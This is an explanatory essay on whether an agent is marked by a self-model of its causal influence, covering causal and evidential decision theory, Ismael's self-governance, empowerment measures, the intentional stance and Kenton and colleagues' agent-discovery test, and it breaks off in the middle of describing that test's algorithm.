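# Self-models of causal influence as a marker of agency

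## What does decision theory assume about the thing it is applied to?

Decision theory is the theory of which option to choose, given the probability and value of each possible outcome. Economists use it to model buyers and firms, philosophers use it to study rational choice, and engineers build versions of it into robots and software. People disagree about which systems it properly applies to. In the loosest sense, an *agent* is anything that acts, including thermostats, bacteria and language models (the text-trained programs behind chatbots) as well as people. Some philosophers and AI researchers favour a narrower definition, under which an agent must also represent the effects of its own actions.

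Suppose a greenhouse contains two devices that read the same thermometer. A forecaster predicts the temperature an hour from now and writes it to a log that nobody reads. A controller does a similar calculation and switches a heater on or off. Both could have equally good models of how the greenhouse warms and cools, but the question "what should it do?" makes obvious sense for the controller and hardly any for the forecaster. We can ask whether the forecast is accurate, and could even treat accuracy as a goal and work out which number would achieve it, but the number in the log has no effect on the temperature. What the controller does at seven o'clock does affect the temperature at eight, so it has different outcomes to choose between.

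This sort of influence is a weak requirement, since even a metal strip that bends in the cold and closes a circuit has it. It is harder to say whether a system must also represent its influence, and seeing where such a representation would fit in decision theory helps with that question.

### The parts of a decision problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the standard set-up with someone packing for a long walk. The walker chooses between two *acts*, taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, but can't control which of two *states* occurs, rain or no rain. Each combination of an act and a state gives an *outcome*, and each outcome has a *utility*, a number representing how much the walker prefers it.

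| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the walker performs that act:

EU(a) = Σ P_a(o) U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

Taking the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would score 4.4 and taking it 4.

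In the umbrella case, the weather does not depend on whether the agent takes the umbrella, so the same pair of probabilities applies to both acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has an example where the outcome does depend on the act. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He wrongly treats the result as independent of his choice. Studying raises the probability of passing, so the formula needs a separate probability of passing for each act.

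A full set of such probabilities is an *action-effect model*. It represents what follows each possible action, whether or not the system that holds it identifies itself as the actor. The student's teacher could hold the same model of the student. To use it for choosing, the student also has to know that he is the student it describes. Decision theorists represent this knowledge by making the proposition that stands for an act in deliberation first-person, and by centring each possible world under consideration on this agent at this place and time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

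### What makes something an option

The walker's two options were given in advance. Real choosers are not handed a list of options, and Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, asks what determines the options they have. He starts with control. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever they think about it, but whether a hiker turns left or right at a junction depends on the hiker's beliefs and desires and on how these combine into a decision. Roughly, a chooser can perform an act if some change in its beliefs or desires would lead to a decision that brings the act about. This condition does not require free will in any deep sense, and a robot whose program fixes its behaviour can meet it. The greenhouse controller is a doubtful case because it is unclear whether anything inside it counts as a belief or a desire.

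Even when we know what a chooser can do, we still have to describe its options, and the descriptions have to leave out whatever the chooser is unsure of. Suppose you find a blueberry that might, for all you know, be a poisonous tutsan berry. If one of your options is "eat a blueberry", the probability of poisoning given that option is about zero. The formula could then give eating the highest value even if you were fairly sure the berry was poisonous.

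Schwarz raises a further problem, which arises when an agent is mistaken about its options. Suppose an agent believes its options are A and B, when they are really A and C, and both B and C are better than A. It seems wrong to call the agent irrational for not doing C, since it doesn't know it can. It also seems wrong to recommend B, which it cannot do. So neither what the agent can do nor what it believes it can do gives a satisfactory list of options.

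Schwarz's solution draws on robotics. To move left, a robot sends a command to its motors, but the command may fail because the floor is slippery or a glass wall is in the way. If the robot gives such failures a probability of 0.2, it can choose to send the command but can't simply choose to move left. Schwarz proposes that each such control state has a bare tag in the chooser's probabilities, with no built-in description of what the command does. The robot learns what the command does by observing what follows. It might come to expect a move to the left nine times in ten, and revise that figure for wet floors.

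On this picture, ignorance of one's powers is mostly ignorance of what one's commands lead to, and experience can correct it. But Schwarz has to set aside cases where something blocks the decision itself, such as a demon that strikes the chooser down just before it decides to turn left. He otherwise asks little of a chooser. An experienced marksman picks among thousands of slightly different postures without being able to describe any of them, and nobody has to calculate expected utilities consciously. But something in the chooser has to link its commands with their usual effects.

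### Observing and intervening

The phrase "the probability of an outcome if the agent performs the act" has two readings. The usual illustration is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A fall in air pressure makes the mercury drop and, shortly afterwards, brings a storm. Someone who sees the mercury drop should therefore expect a storm, but someone who forces it down by hand should not.

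*Conditioning* is updating on a fact as evidence, including evidence about that fact's causes, and is written P(storm | drop). *Intervention* is setting a variable from outside, so that its value carries no evidence about its usual causes. It is written P(storm | do(drop)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives numbers for a case with the same structure as the barometer example, so they can be used here. Suppose the pressure falls on 20% of days. On those days the mercury drops with probability 0.9 and a storm comes with probability 0.9; on other days each has probability 0.1.

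- **Conditioning.** The mercury drops on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of days. On about 69% of those days the pressure has fallen. So P(storm | drop) ≈ 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 ≈ 0.65.
- **Intervention.** Forcing the mercury down cuts its link with the pressure, which still falls on 20% of days. So P(storm | do(drop)) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, the ordinary chance of a storm.

Whether forcing a barometer reading counts as an intervention depends on how it is done. Woodward (2007) points out that someone could lower the reading by lowering the air pressure itself, which would also change the storm. That would not be an intervention on the barometer in the required sense.

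Each reading yields a decision theory:

Causal: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) U(o)

Evidential: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Causal decision theory rates an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory rates it by what it would be evidence for. The two theories agree about whether to pack an umbrella, because packing one is no evidence about the weather. They can disagree when an action and an outcome share a cause.

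Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theorists is about whether to condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Stern explains in *Decision and Intervention* (2019) that, on their view, both camps can use the same rule. An agent who follows it gets the causal theorist's advice when she represents herself as intervening and the evidential theorist's when she does not. If so, the right advice for an agent depends partly on how she models her own acts.

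This may lean too hard on the word "intervening". Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that an intervention in the technical sense requires some cause of the act that is independent of its other causes in the model. A robot whose program and inputs fully determine its actions may have no such cause, and robots still face decisions. A random muscle twitch, on the other hand, could pass the technical test, and nobody chooses a twitch. He prefers an older version of causal decision theory, due to David Lewis and Brian Skyrms, in which the chooser weighs up several hypotheses about what depends on what:

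EU(a) = Σ P(K) U(K & a), summed over the hypotheses K.

For Lewis, each K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. Dropping the do-notation therefore moves the agent's beliefs about its own influence into K rather than removing them. Evidential decision theory needs only probabilities that connect the agent's acts with outcomes, and those can record mere correlation. Tying agency to a *causal* self-model therefore adds a requirement that one of the two main decision theories does not have.

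### Description and advice

Decision theory can fit a system in two different senses. In the descriptive sense, it predicts or summarises what the system does. An observer could give the greenhouse controller a utility function with a peak at 20 degrees and predict the heater's behaviour very well. Nothing inside the controller has to correspond to that function. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* likewise says that people need only act *as if* they maximised expected utility.

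Representation theorems show that if a set of preferences meets certain consistency conditions, some combination of probabilities and utilities will reproduce it. The combination need not match what the chooser believes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person muddled about bets on a coin chooses as if heads had a probability of 60%, although past tosses have led him to put it at 40%. Researchers can narrow the gap between fitted probabilities and actual beliefs by estimating the beliefs separately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does this for a language model that moves around a small grid world rendered in text. It combines estimates of the model's beliefs about the grid with preferences inferred from its behaviour, and checks whether its actions are consistent with them. This method is still descriptive, but it examines the model more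 closely than fitting probabilities and utilities to its choices alone.

In the advisory sense, decision theory gives the system advice that it could follow. "Switch the heater off at eleven, because the sun will provide enough heat after that" is good advice for the gardener who sets the controller, but a controller with a fixed threshold cannot follow it. Advice in this sense does not have to be in words. A different controller might predict the temperature with the heater on and with it off, and act by comparing the two. If the sun's heat is added to its predictions, it will switch the heater off at eleven.

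Decision theory can fit a system well in one sense without fitting it well in the other. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, notes that anything that guides an agent's choice must do so through the agent's own beliefs, while an outside assessor can use facts the agent lacks. Bermúdez concludes that decision theory cannot guide, assess and explain choices all at once, and ultimately that it can do none of the three. Buchak finds the first conclusion mostly convincing but doubts the second, because a theory might be a sound standard for assessing choices without being useful to the chooser. Schwarz mentions a *constitutive* reading, under which decision theory implicitly defines what it is to have certain beliefs and desires. This reading would narrow the gap between description and advice, since someone who accepts it could say that a system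 the theory describes well enough has beliefs that advice can influence.

### Policies, world models and language models

In AI research, a *policy* is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does. Both greenhouse controllers have one, even the one that makes no predictions. A *world model* is a representation that can be used to predict the environment's next state, and the forecaster may have an excellent one. Usage of this term varies. *Active Inference* (2026) cites a review by Ding and colleagues that separates models meant to capture how the external world works from models meant to predict its future states. Neither kind of model has to include the system itself.

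Some definitions of agency require more than a policy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) lists as one of its conditions an "outcome model", the capacity to represent relationships between actions and outcomes. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) goes further and requires a world model that includes the agent's own place in the world. To deliberate, the agent copies this model for each option, represents itself performing that option in the copy, and compares the results.

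Language models are a hard case because their training has two phases that resemble the two greenhouse devices. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict existing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text is fixed, so a wrong guess does not change what comes next. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) calls models at this stage "passive predictors" because nothing in the training rewards them for working out the consequences of their own outputs. *Post-training* then shapes how the model itself responds, for example by rewarding good answers. Each token the model writes now becomes part of the input for the next one, and an early token can help or spoil the whole answer. That puts the model in something like the controller's position. Whether the model represents itself as being in that position is a separate, empirical question.

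Under this proposal, a system is an agent when it has a *self-model of influence*, meaning its own representation of how its actions change the world and how the world changes it. Such a system could follow decision theory as advice, whereas the theory can at most describe the behavior of a system without this model.

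## Why might modelling one's own influence make something an agent?

Many things accomplish a lot without representing what they do, so the proposal needs an argument. The philosopher Jenann Ismael provides much of one in *Self-Organization and Self-Governance* (2010). She starts by contrasting two ways a system with many parts can produce orderly behaviour.

### Colonies and ships

A termite colony builds elaborate structures, explores its territory and stores food for the winter, but no termite plans any of this. Each one responds in a fixed way to its immediate surroundings, and the order comes from many such responses together. Ismael calls this *self-organisation*, and it can look a lot like planning. If you cut a hydra (a small freshwater animal) in half, the upper half grows a new tail and the lower half a new head. This happens because the hydra's cells release chemicals whose concentration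 varies along the body, and the local concentration switches genes on or off. The animal never gathers information about its whole body in one place.

Ismael contrasts the colony with a ship, including its crew and instruments. As in the colony, nobody needs to understand the whole. Each member of the crew follows a simple script, such as taking a sighting or looking after one piece of equipment. But officers use all the readings to plot the ship's position on a map, compare it with the destination, pick a direction and send orders back to the crew. The ship moves, the next readings reflect the movement, and the officers plot the position again. Ismael calls this cycle a *self-representational loop* and describes systems that use one to steer as *self-governing*. Her definition also covers a missile with onboard GPS and an army under central command.

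The map makes the ship more flexible. Ismael explains this using a *response function*, which maps each stimulus to a response. A colony does more or less the same thing every time it is in the same conditions. An animal that learns by conditioning can change its response function, but only through sustained experience, so it can't keep up with things that change faster than it learns. For anything that moves around freely, its own location changes that fast. The same lighthouse might be a reason to turn left on one voyage and right on the next. A ship that represents its own position separately from the layout of the coast can work out the right response each time. This takes a lot of computation, so Ismael expects self-governing systems to do it sparingly. The human heart and immune system work without this kind of computation.

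Self-governing systems are also easier to influence from outside, because there is one place to send a message. A legislature that wants Walmart to stop selling bullets can order the head office to stop, but an ant colony has no head office that could receive such an order. Advice can reach a self-governing system, in the sense used earlier for the greenhouse.

In *On Being Some-One*, Ismael argues that a system becomes an agent in its own right when its parts pool their information and the system uses it to decide what is best for the whole. She counts walking across a room as something a person does, because the person's deliberation can take charge of it, and regulating the flow of blood as something the person's body does. At the end of the paper, she makes the distinction less sharp, since people type and drive more or less deliberately and deliberation can play many different roles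 in what they do.

### Why a chooser needs causes

Self-location isn't quite enough for steering. A train passenger can follow their position on a phone map without knowing how to change it. The officers also need to know what their orders will do to the ship. *Freedom, Compulsion, and Causation* (2007), another of Ismael's papers, discusses why choosers need this kind of knowledge.

Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1913 that causes don't seem to appear in the fundamental laws of physics. Newton's laws, for example, let you calculate earlier states of the universe from later ones just as well as later from earlier. Nancy Cartwright replied in 1979 that even so, nobody can choose sensibly without causal information. Without it, you can't tell a sign of an outcome, such as a barometer reading that predicts a storm, from a way of bringing that outcome about.

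Part of the explanation is that causal information is about interventions, and an intervention comes from outside the system being studied. A model of the whole universe leaves nothing outside, and Judea Pearl accepts that causality disappears from such a model. But Ismael adds that actions still look like interventions to the system performing them, if that system is part of the universe it is representing.

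Her reason concerns predicting a decision while you are still making it. If a friend wonders whether you will go for a walk, your past habits are good evidence. But if you are making up your mind about it, whichever answer you settle on will correctly describe what you decided, so wanting to be right doesn't help you choose. You have to ask whether you should go, which leads you to ask what would happen if you did something else, and that is a question about causes. A decision doesn't guarantee its result, though. Someone who decides to make a delicious risotto may fail, so a good chooser needs an accurate idea of how reliably decisions lead to results.

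Ismael limits the claim to a particular person at the moment of deciding, so she can agree that someone who has abandoned ten diets has excellent evidence about how the eleventh will go. The same person can predict next month's decisions in the ordinary way.

Ismael also thinks that being an agent takes more than including oneself in one's model of the world. Suppose you are watching your child play in a video arcade, with your hand resting on the console of another machine. You notice that your restless movements control some of the action on that machine's screen. You try the knobs and pedals, find out what each one does, and start playing. Unlike a spectator, who only receives information from the screen, a player also sends information in, and can use this to distinguish what they are doing from what merely happens.

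The view that causal thinking belongs to creatures that intervene is older than Ismael's paper. *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) traces it to a 1993 paper by Peter Menzies and Huw Price, who compared causation to colour. What counts as red depends partly on human eyes, and on their account what counts as a cause depends partly on our ability to intervene. James Woodward objected that this makes causation too subjective, because the relationships we exploit when we act exist whether or not anyone exploits them. Price replied in 2007 that the relevant perspective is shared by any creature that knows about the past, doesn't know the future, and acts towards it. Everyone in that position will agree about what causes what, so the account allows a kind of objectivity.

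The case for self-models requires only the weaker claim that anything that makes choices has to use causal information. That claim is consistent with both Woodward's view and Price's, so the case doesn't depend on which of them is right.

### The argument in steps

Ismael doesn't set out her argument in this form, but her papers together suggest something like the following:

1. Some systems face circumstances that change too fast for fixed or slowly learned responses.
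2. Such a system does better if it represents its own situation and works out its response from that.
3. To work out a response, it has to compare what would happen under each of the actions open to it.
4. This comparison requires a self-model of influence: the system needs to know what the actions would bring about, how the world would affect it in turn, and that the actions are its own.
5. A description in terms of goals and choices is literally true of a system that chooses by such a comparison. For any other system it is at best a useful summary.
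6. A system is an agent if and only if such a description is literally true of it.
7. So a system is an agent if and only if it has a self-model of influence and uses it to choose.

Steps 1 and 2 explain why evolution or an engineer would produce such a system, but the conclusion follows without them. Evidential decision theorists could accept most of step 4 but would say that a chooser only needs to know what its actions indicate. Daniel Dennett and his followers reject step 5. Step 6 is partly a decision about how to use the word "agent", and many biologists use it differently.

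### Four components and three strengths

The conclusion combines four things that a system might have separately. The table illustrates them by adding some details to Ismael's ship.

| Component | On the ship | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action-effect model | The officers know how far a given turn of the rudder swings the bow | They try rudder positions at random |
| Identification of oneself as the actor | They know which of the vessels on the chart is theirs | They have a perfect chart of three ships and don't know which one obeys them |
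| Model of how the world acts on oneself | They allow for a current that carries the ship east | They plan a straight course and drift off it |
| Use in choosing | They pick a course by comparing where each would lead | They plot courses all night while the ship holds its old heading |

The self-model of influence consists of the action-effect model, the identification, and the model of how the world acts on oneself. Having this self-model is distinct from using it.

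Claims linking self-models to agency also vary in strength. One could claim that a self-model of influence is *necessary* for agency, so that nothing without one is an agent, or that it is *sufficient*, so that everything with one is. A more cautious claim is that a self-model is *evidence* of agency, and that this evidence is stronger the more complete the self-model is and the more the system relies on it.

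### Measuring influence

A system can have a great deal of influence and represent none of it. Researchers have a measure of influence that leaves representation out. It is called *empowerment*, and Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the maximum amount of information that a system's actions can carry to its later observations:

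Empowerment = max I(A; S), taken over all ways of choosing the actions A.

Here S is what the system's sensors register after it acts, and I(A; S) is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning the action reduces uncertainty about S. The definition treats actions as interventions, so a barometer doesn't count as influencing the storm that follows a fall in its mercury.

If every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. For example, suppose an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west or stay put, and can sense where it is. In the open, it can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. At the end of a corridor it can only stay or go back, so it has 1 bit, and in a sealed cell it has 0. With five steps in the open, there are 3,125 sequences of moves, but they lead to only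 61 different squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits.

The maximum in the definition matters when many actions do the same thing. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picked among them uniformly, its actions would carry only about 0.05 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Its empowerment is about 0.69 nats, the value for two distinct options, because the agent reaches the maximum by choosing the one different action half the time.

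The measure applies even if nobody acts in this maximising way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains that, for human power, the maximisation scores a situation and doesn't predict what the person in it will do. For example, someone next to an unlocked door can leave even if they never try the handle.

Salge and colleagues distinguish a system's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and surroundings, from the system's own estimate, which depends on its world model and may be wrong. Knowledge can also change how much influence a system can use. If a lift has two buttons whose wiring is swapped half the time and you can't tell which wiring is in force, either button is equally likely to take you up or down. Your presses then carry no information about where you end up, whereas they carry one bit if you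 know the wiring. A system's sensors also limit its influence over what it observes. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows, for a deterministic model, that this influence can't exceed the system's influence over the state of the world, and is smaller if the sensors can't fully distinguish the states it could bring about.

Some recent work uses empowerment as a test or indicator of agency. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) measures empowerment over only the action sequences that fit within a system's budget, and a system that scores about zero fails the paper's difference-making test for agenthood. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies a related measure to language models that act over many turns. The measure is how much information a model's actual choices carry about later states, without maximising over other ways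 of choosing. In a text version of a five-by-five grid, the score was very low when immovable boxes trapped the model, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when the model could push the boxes. Across text games, web browsing and tool use, the score correlated strongly with how well models did at their tasks.

Their estimator uses only observations, actions and later observations. A high score shows that a model's actions affect what it later observes, but not whether the model represents that effect. Even a thermostat's metal strip could score up to one bit, because it can close the circuit or leave it open.

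### Agency without a self-model

Dennett instead asks how best to predict a system. Under the *physical stance*, an observer predicts it from the laws of physics. Under the *intentional stance*, the observer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain its parabolic path, but Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. Dennett thinks that the cases form a continuum, with "no theoretically motivated threshold" at which talk of beliefs and goals becomes literally true. If he is right, step 5 of the argument assumes a sharp boundary between agents and other systems that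 doesn't exist.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical version of this idea. They take a system's policy and look for an imaginary environment, with a built-in goal, in which that policy would be optimal. If there is one, an observer can consistently treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to reach that goal. Such an environment always exists, because you can imagine one where success doesn't depend on the system's actions, so every policy is equally good. Deterministic policies also have environments in which they are *uniquely* optimal, such as one where any deviation makes success impossible.

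This method can attribute strange beliefs. Suppose a system only needs to succeed once. If its first step succeeds, it enters room X, and if the step fails, it enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Even if X is nine times as likely, the best policy is to act as if it were in Y, since in X it has already succeeded. An observer could explain this behaviour by saying that the system is certain it is in Y, although a system that tracked the evidence would give Y a probability of one in ten.

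This result makes it hard to pick out agents by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal, since the behaviour of every system passes. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way yet of saying which attributions are natural. Orseau and colleagues had proposed one, which is to weigh explanations by their simplicity. They compare two sets of descriptions of a system: "device" descriptions, which map inputs to outputs, and "agent" descriptions, which give a goal and assume that the system pursues it fairly well. If the two sets start out equally probable,

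P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device descriptions give to the observed behaviour. If M_g is eight times M_d, the probability that the system is an agent is 8/9. A goal that amounts to "do exactly this, or all is lost" is about as long as a list of the behaviour, so a preference for short descriptions counts against it.

By this standard, a system can be an agent without planning anything. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that picks a move directly from the board position, and it plays well even without the program's search through future moves. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. However, if the observer allows any computer program as a device description, some of those programs will work out the best actions for a given goal.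 An agent's device description is then only a fixed number of bits longer than its agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by also penalising programs that take a long time to run. How clearly agents stand out therefore depends on the observer's assumptions, and the paper's subtitle calls its definition relative.

Hallgren (2026) takes this observer-dependence further in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*. A slime mould has no brain but can find the shortest path through a maze. Hallgren argues that a control theorist would see feedback loops with set points, a developmental biologist would see goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist might see no agent. Each would use a compressed description that suits their own predictions.

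Ismael replies to Dennett that self-governing systems really do differ from termite colonies in how their behaviour comes about. Something in a self-governing system represents goals and works out how to achieve them, and this process, which termite colonies lack, produces the behaviour. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) similarly object to the intentional stance because predicting behaviour is different from explaining its mechanism. But Ismael admits that she has no clean behavioural test for self-governance. One might look for behaviour more complex than the stimuli that prompt it, but nobody has a neutral way to measure how complex a stimulus is.

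I think both sides are answering a reasonable question.

How a system works inside may not matter for predicting it, but it matters a great deal for advising it. A greenhouse controller that can take advice might behave for months exactly like one that can't.

Feedback offers another route to agency without a self-model. *Feedback is central to agency* defines agents as devices whose behaviour depends on its own consequences, in a way that pushes the world towards some target across many environments. A thermostat qualifies, and so does a self-driving car that simulates several plans and picks the best, which the essay treats as a powerful special case. A car that follows a hard-coded route doesn't. The essay's best counterexample to the self-model view is a tree, which grows less where something blocks the light, replaces lost limbs and redirects its roots when its water source moves, all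 without any internal search as far as anyone knows. Ismael could accept all of this and reply that the tree adjusts only after the water has moved, whereas a system with a self-model could prepare for a drought it had only been told about.

Biologists and philosophers of biology often require even less for agency. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti, 2023) summarises the 2009 definition of *minimal agency* by Barandiaran and colleagues as three conditions: the system establishes its own individuality, its interaction with its surroundings is asymmetric (roughly, the system is the one acting), and norms govern the interaction, so that it can go well or badly for the system. These conditions don't require representation, and bacteria meet all three. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) also counts all living organisms, including bacteria,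 as agents.

Barzegar and colleagues treat modelling as the hallmark of agency and hold that more complex models make more complex agents. But they define a model so loosely that any system has one if it sorts information from its environment and uses the result in later interactions. They allow that a group of four electrons might qualify. An account on which agency comes in degrees needs a stricter definition, because under this one almost everything would count as having a little agency.

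### Two counterexamples

A swimming bacterium compares the concentration of sugar around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier. It tends to keep going if the concentration is rising, and otherwise to tumble and set off in a random direction. This works only because the bacterium's swimming influences what it senses, but nothing in the bacterium is known to represent where swimming or tumbling would lead.

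If the bacterium is an agent, a self-model isn't necessary for agency. Someone defending the necessity claim can say that the bacterium is an agent only in a loose sense, but they must then explain what the stricter sense is for. Ismael's papers suggest that it picks out systems that can weigh options and take advice. The necessity claim is plausible for agents of that sort, but false for agency as biologists use the word. The bacterium doesn't count against the sufficiency claim, which concerns only systems that have self-models. A self-model can also still be evidence of agency, as long as the lack of one isn't taken as proof that a system isn't an agent.

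The other counterexample is a system that has an accurate model of its influence but no preferences. Evans and colleagues describe a machine that comes close, with a sensor, an actuator and a learning component. Whenever the actuator does something, the learning component predicts the sensor's reading, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and corrects itself. Eventually it has a good model of what the machine's actions do. Suppose the machine always picks its actions at random and has no preferences, including for accurate predictions. Even if its model of its influence were complete, decision theory wouldn't favour any action, because the expected utility formula needs utilities as well as probabilities.

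So having a self-model of influence is not sufficient for being an agent that decision theory can advise. Having one and using it to choose may well be sufficient, but partly because the machine then also has preferences. A designer could supply these by making the machine seek out states where its empowerment is high, as Salge and colleagues propose for robots without a specific task. The preferences would still be an addition to the machine's knowledge, since a machine can know which room has more exits without wanting to be in it.

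This case is consistent with both the necessity claim and the claim about evidence. In animals, a self-model may be fairly strong evidence of agency, because processing information takes energy and evolution is unlikely to maintain an elaborate self-model that never affects behaviour. The evidence is weaker for a language model, which could learn a description of its own influence from text without having any use for it.

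### Functional agency

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a position paper from IBM Research, puts a graded version of the idea to work. It says that a system has *functional agency* if it meets three conditions:

- **Action generation:** it can generate actions towards some objective, based on information from its environment.
- **Outcome model:** it can represent relationships between actions and outcomes.
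- **Adaptation:** when those relationships change, it can adapt its behaviour so as to maintain or improve its performance.

The outcome model is an action-effect model, and the other two conditions require the system to use it. The paper grades outcome models by the kinds of questions they can answer. Language models rank lowest because they represent correlations between prompts and responses. Self-driving cars rank higher because they model the effects of steering and braking, and humans rank highest because they can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently. The thermostat has no outcome model. Its design works because of how heating affects temperature, much as the bacterium's design works because of how swimming affects what it senses.

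The paper offers these grades as illustrations and doesn't test the systems. Its lowest grade requires only correlations, which is less than Ismael's argument requires. The paper also doesn't require a system to identify itself as the actor or to model how the world acts on it. A robotic gripper can meet all three conditions by learning how its grip moves objects and adjusting when one of its fingers becomes less responsive.

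The adaptation condition comes from earlier work by Kenton and colleagues, who define agents as systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their actions influenced the world differently. The condition is practical because an experimenter can test it by changing what a system's actions do and watching whether its behaviour changes.

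## Can agency be detected by changing what a system's actions do?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops the adaptation condition into a formal test for agents. The idea is that agents act for reasons, so if the expected consequences of an action are the reason for it, changing the consequences should change the action. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit meets the condition, because it would probably charge something different if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

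### A mouse on ice

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for finding the cheese and 0 for missing it, so its expected utility is its chance of finding the cheese.

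If the mouse chooses right, it can arrive there and find the cheese (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675) or slide left and find it there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025), so its total chance of success is 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so it should choose right.

Now suppose an experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 and going left with 0.70, so the mouse should go left. Next, the experimenter restores that probability to 0.9 but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes where it intends only a quarter of the time. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The mouse should again go left, this time because it will probably slide right.

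| Chance of going where it intends | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |

If p is the chance that the mouse goes where it intends and q the chance that the cheese is on the right, choosing right raises the mouse's probability of getting the cheese by (2p − 1)(2q − 1) compared with choosing left. The experimenter has to make a change large enough to alter which choice is better. If p is above 0.5, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.6 still leaves right as the better choice, so the experimenter would learn nothing from a mouse that kept going right. If p is exactly 0.5, the mouse's choice doesn't affect where it ends up, so it has no reason to care where the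 cheese is.

### Mechanisms and terminal arrows

Kenton and colleagues represent the example with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The mouse's choice influences its position, and its position influences its utility. These three *object-level* variables describe what happens on a single run. Each also has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism for position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for utility is how likely the cheese is to be on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

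Pushing the mouse into the left-hand square on one run is an object-level intervention. It happens after the mouse has settled on a rule, so the rule can't respond to it. A *mechanism intervention* changes something like the ice on every run, so the mouse can learn about the change and adopt a different rule. If it does, the graph gets an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. The arrow means that what determines the mouse's position influences how it chooses, even though the position comes after the choice.

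The mouse responds to both the ice and the cheese, but it only cares about the ice because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues capture this difference with *terminal* arrows. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter stops W from affecting anything else; and
- V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter stops V from affecting anything.

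The arrow from the cheese to the decision rule meets both conditions. It meets the first because the mouse's utility has no further effects to remove. It meets the second because, if a strong wind decided where the mouse ended up, the mouse's choice would have no effects and the mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese. The arrow from the ice to the decision rule fails the first condition, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if the experimenter handed out cheese at random, wherever the mouse was standing.

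### Finding the agents

Algorithm 1 produces the graph from experiments:

1. Take any two variables, hold all the others fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. If it does under any settings of the others, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
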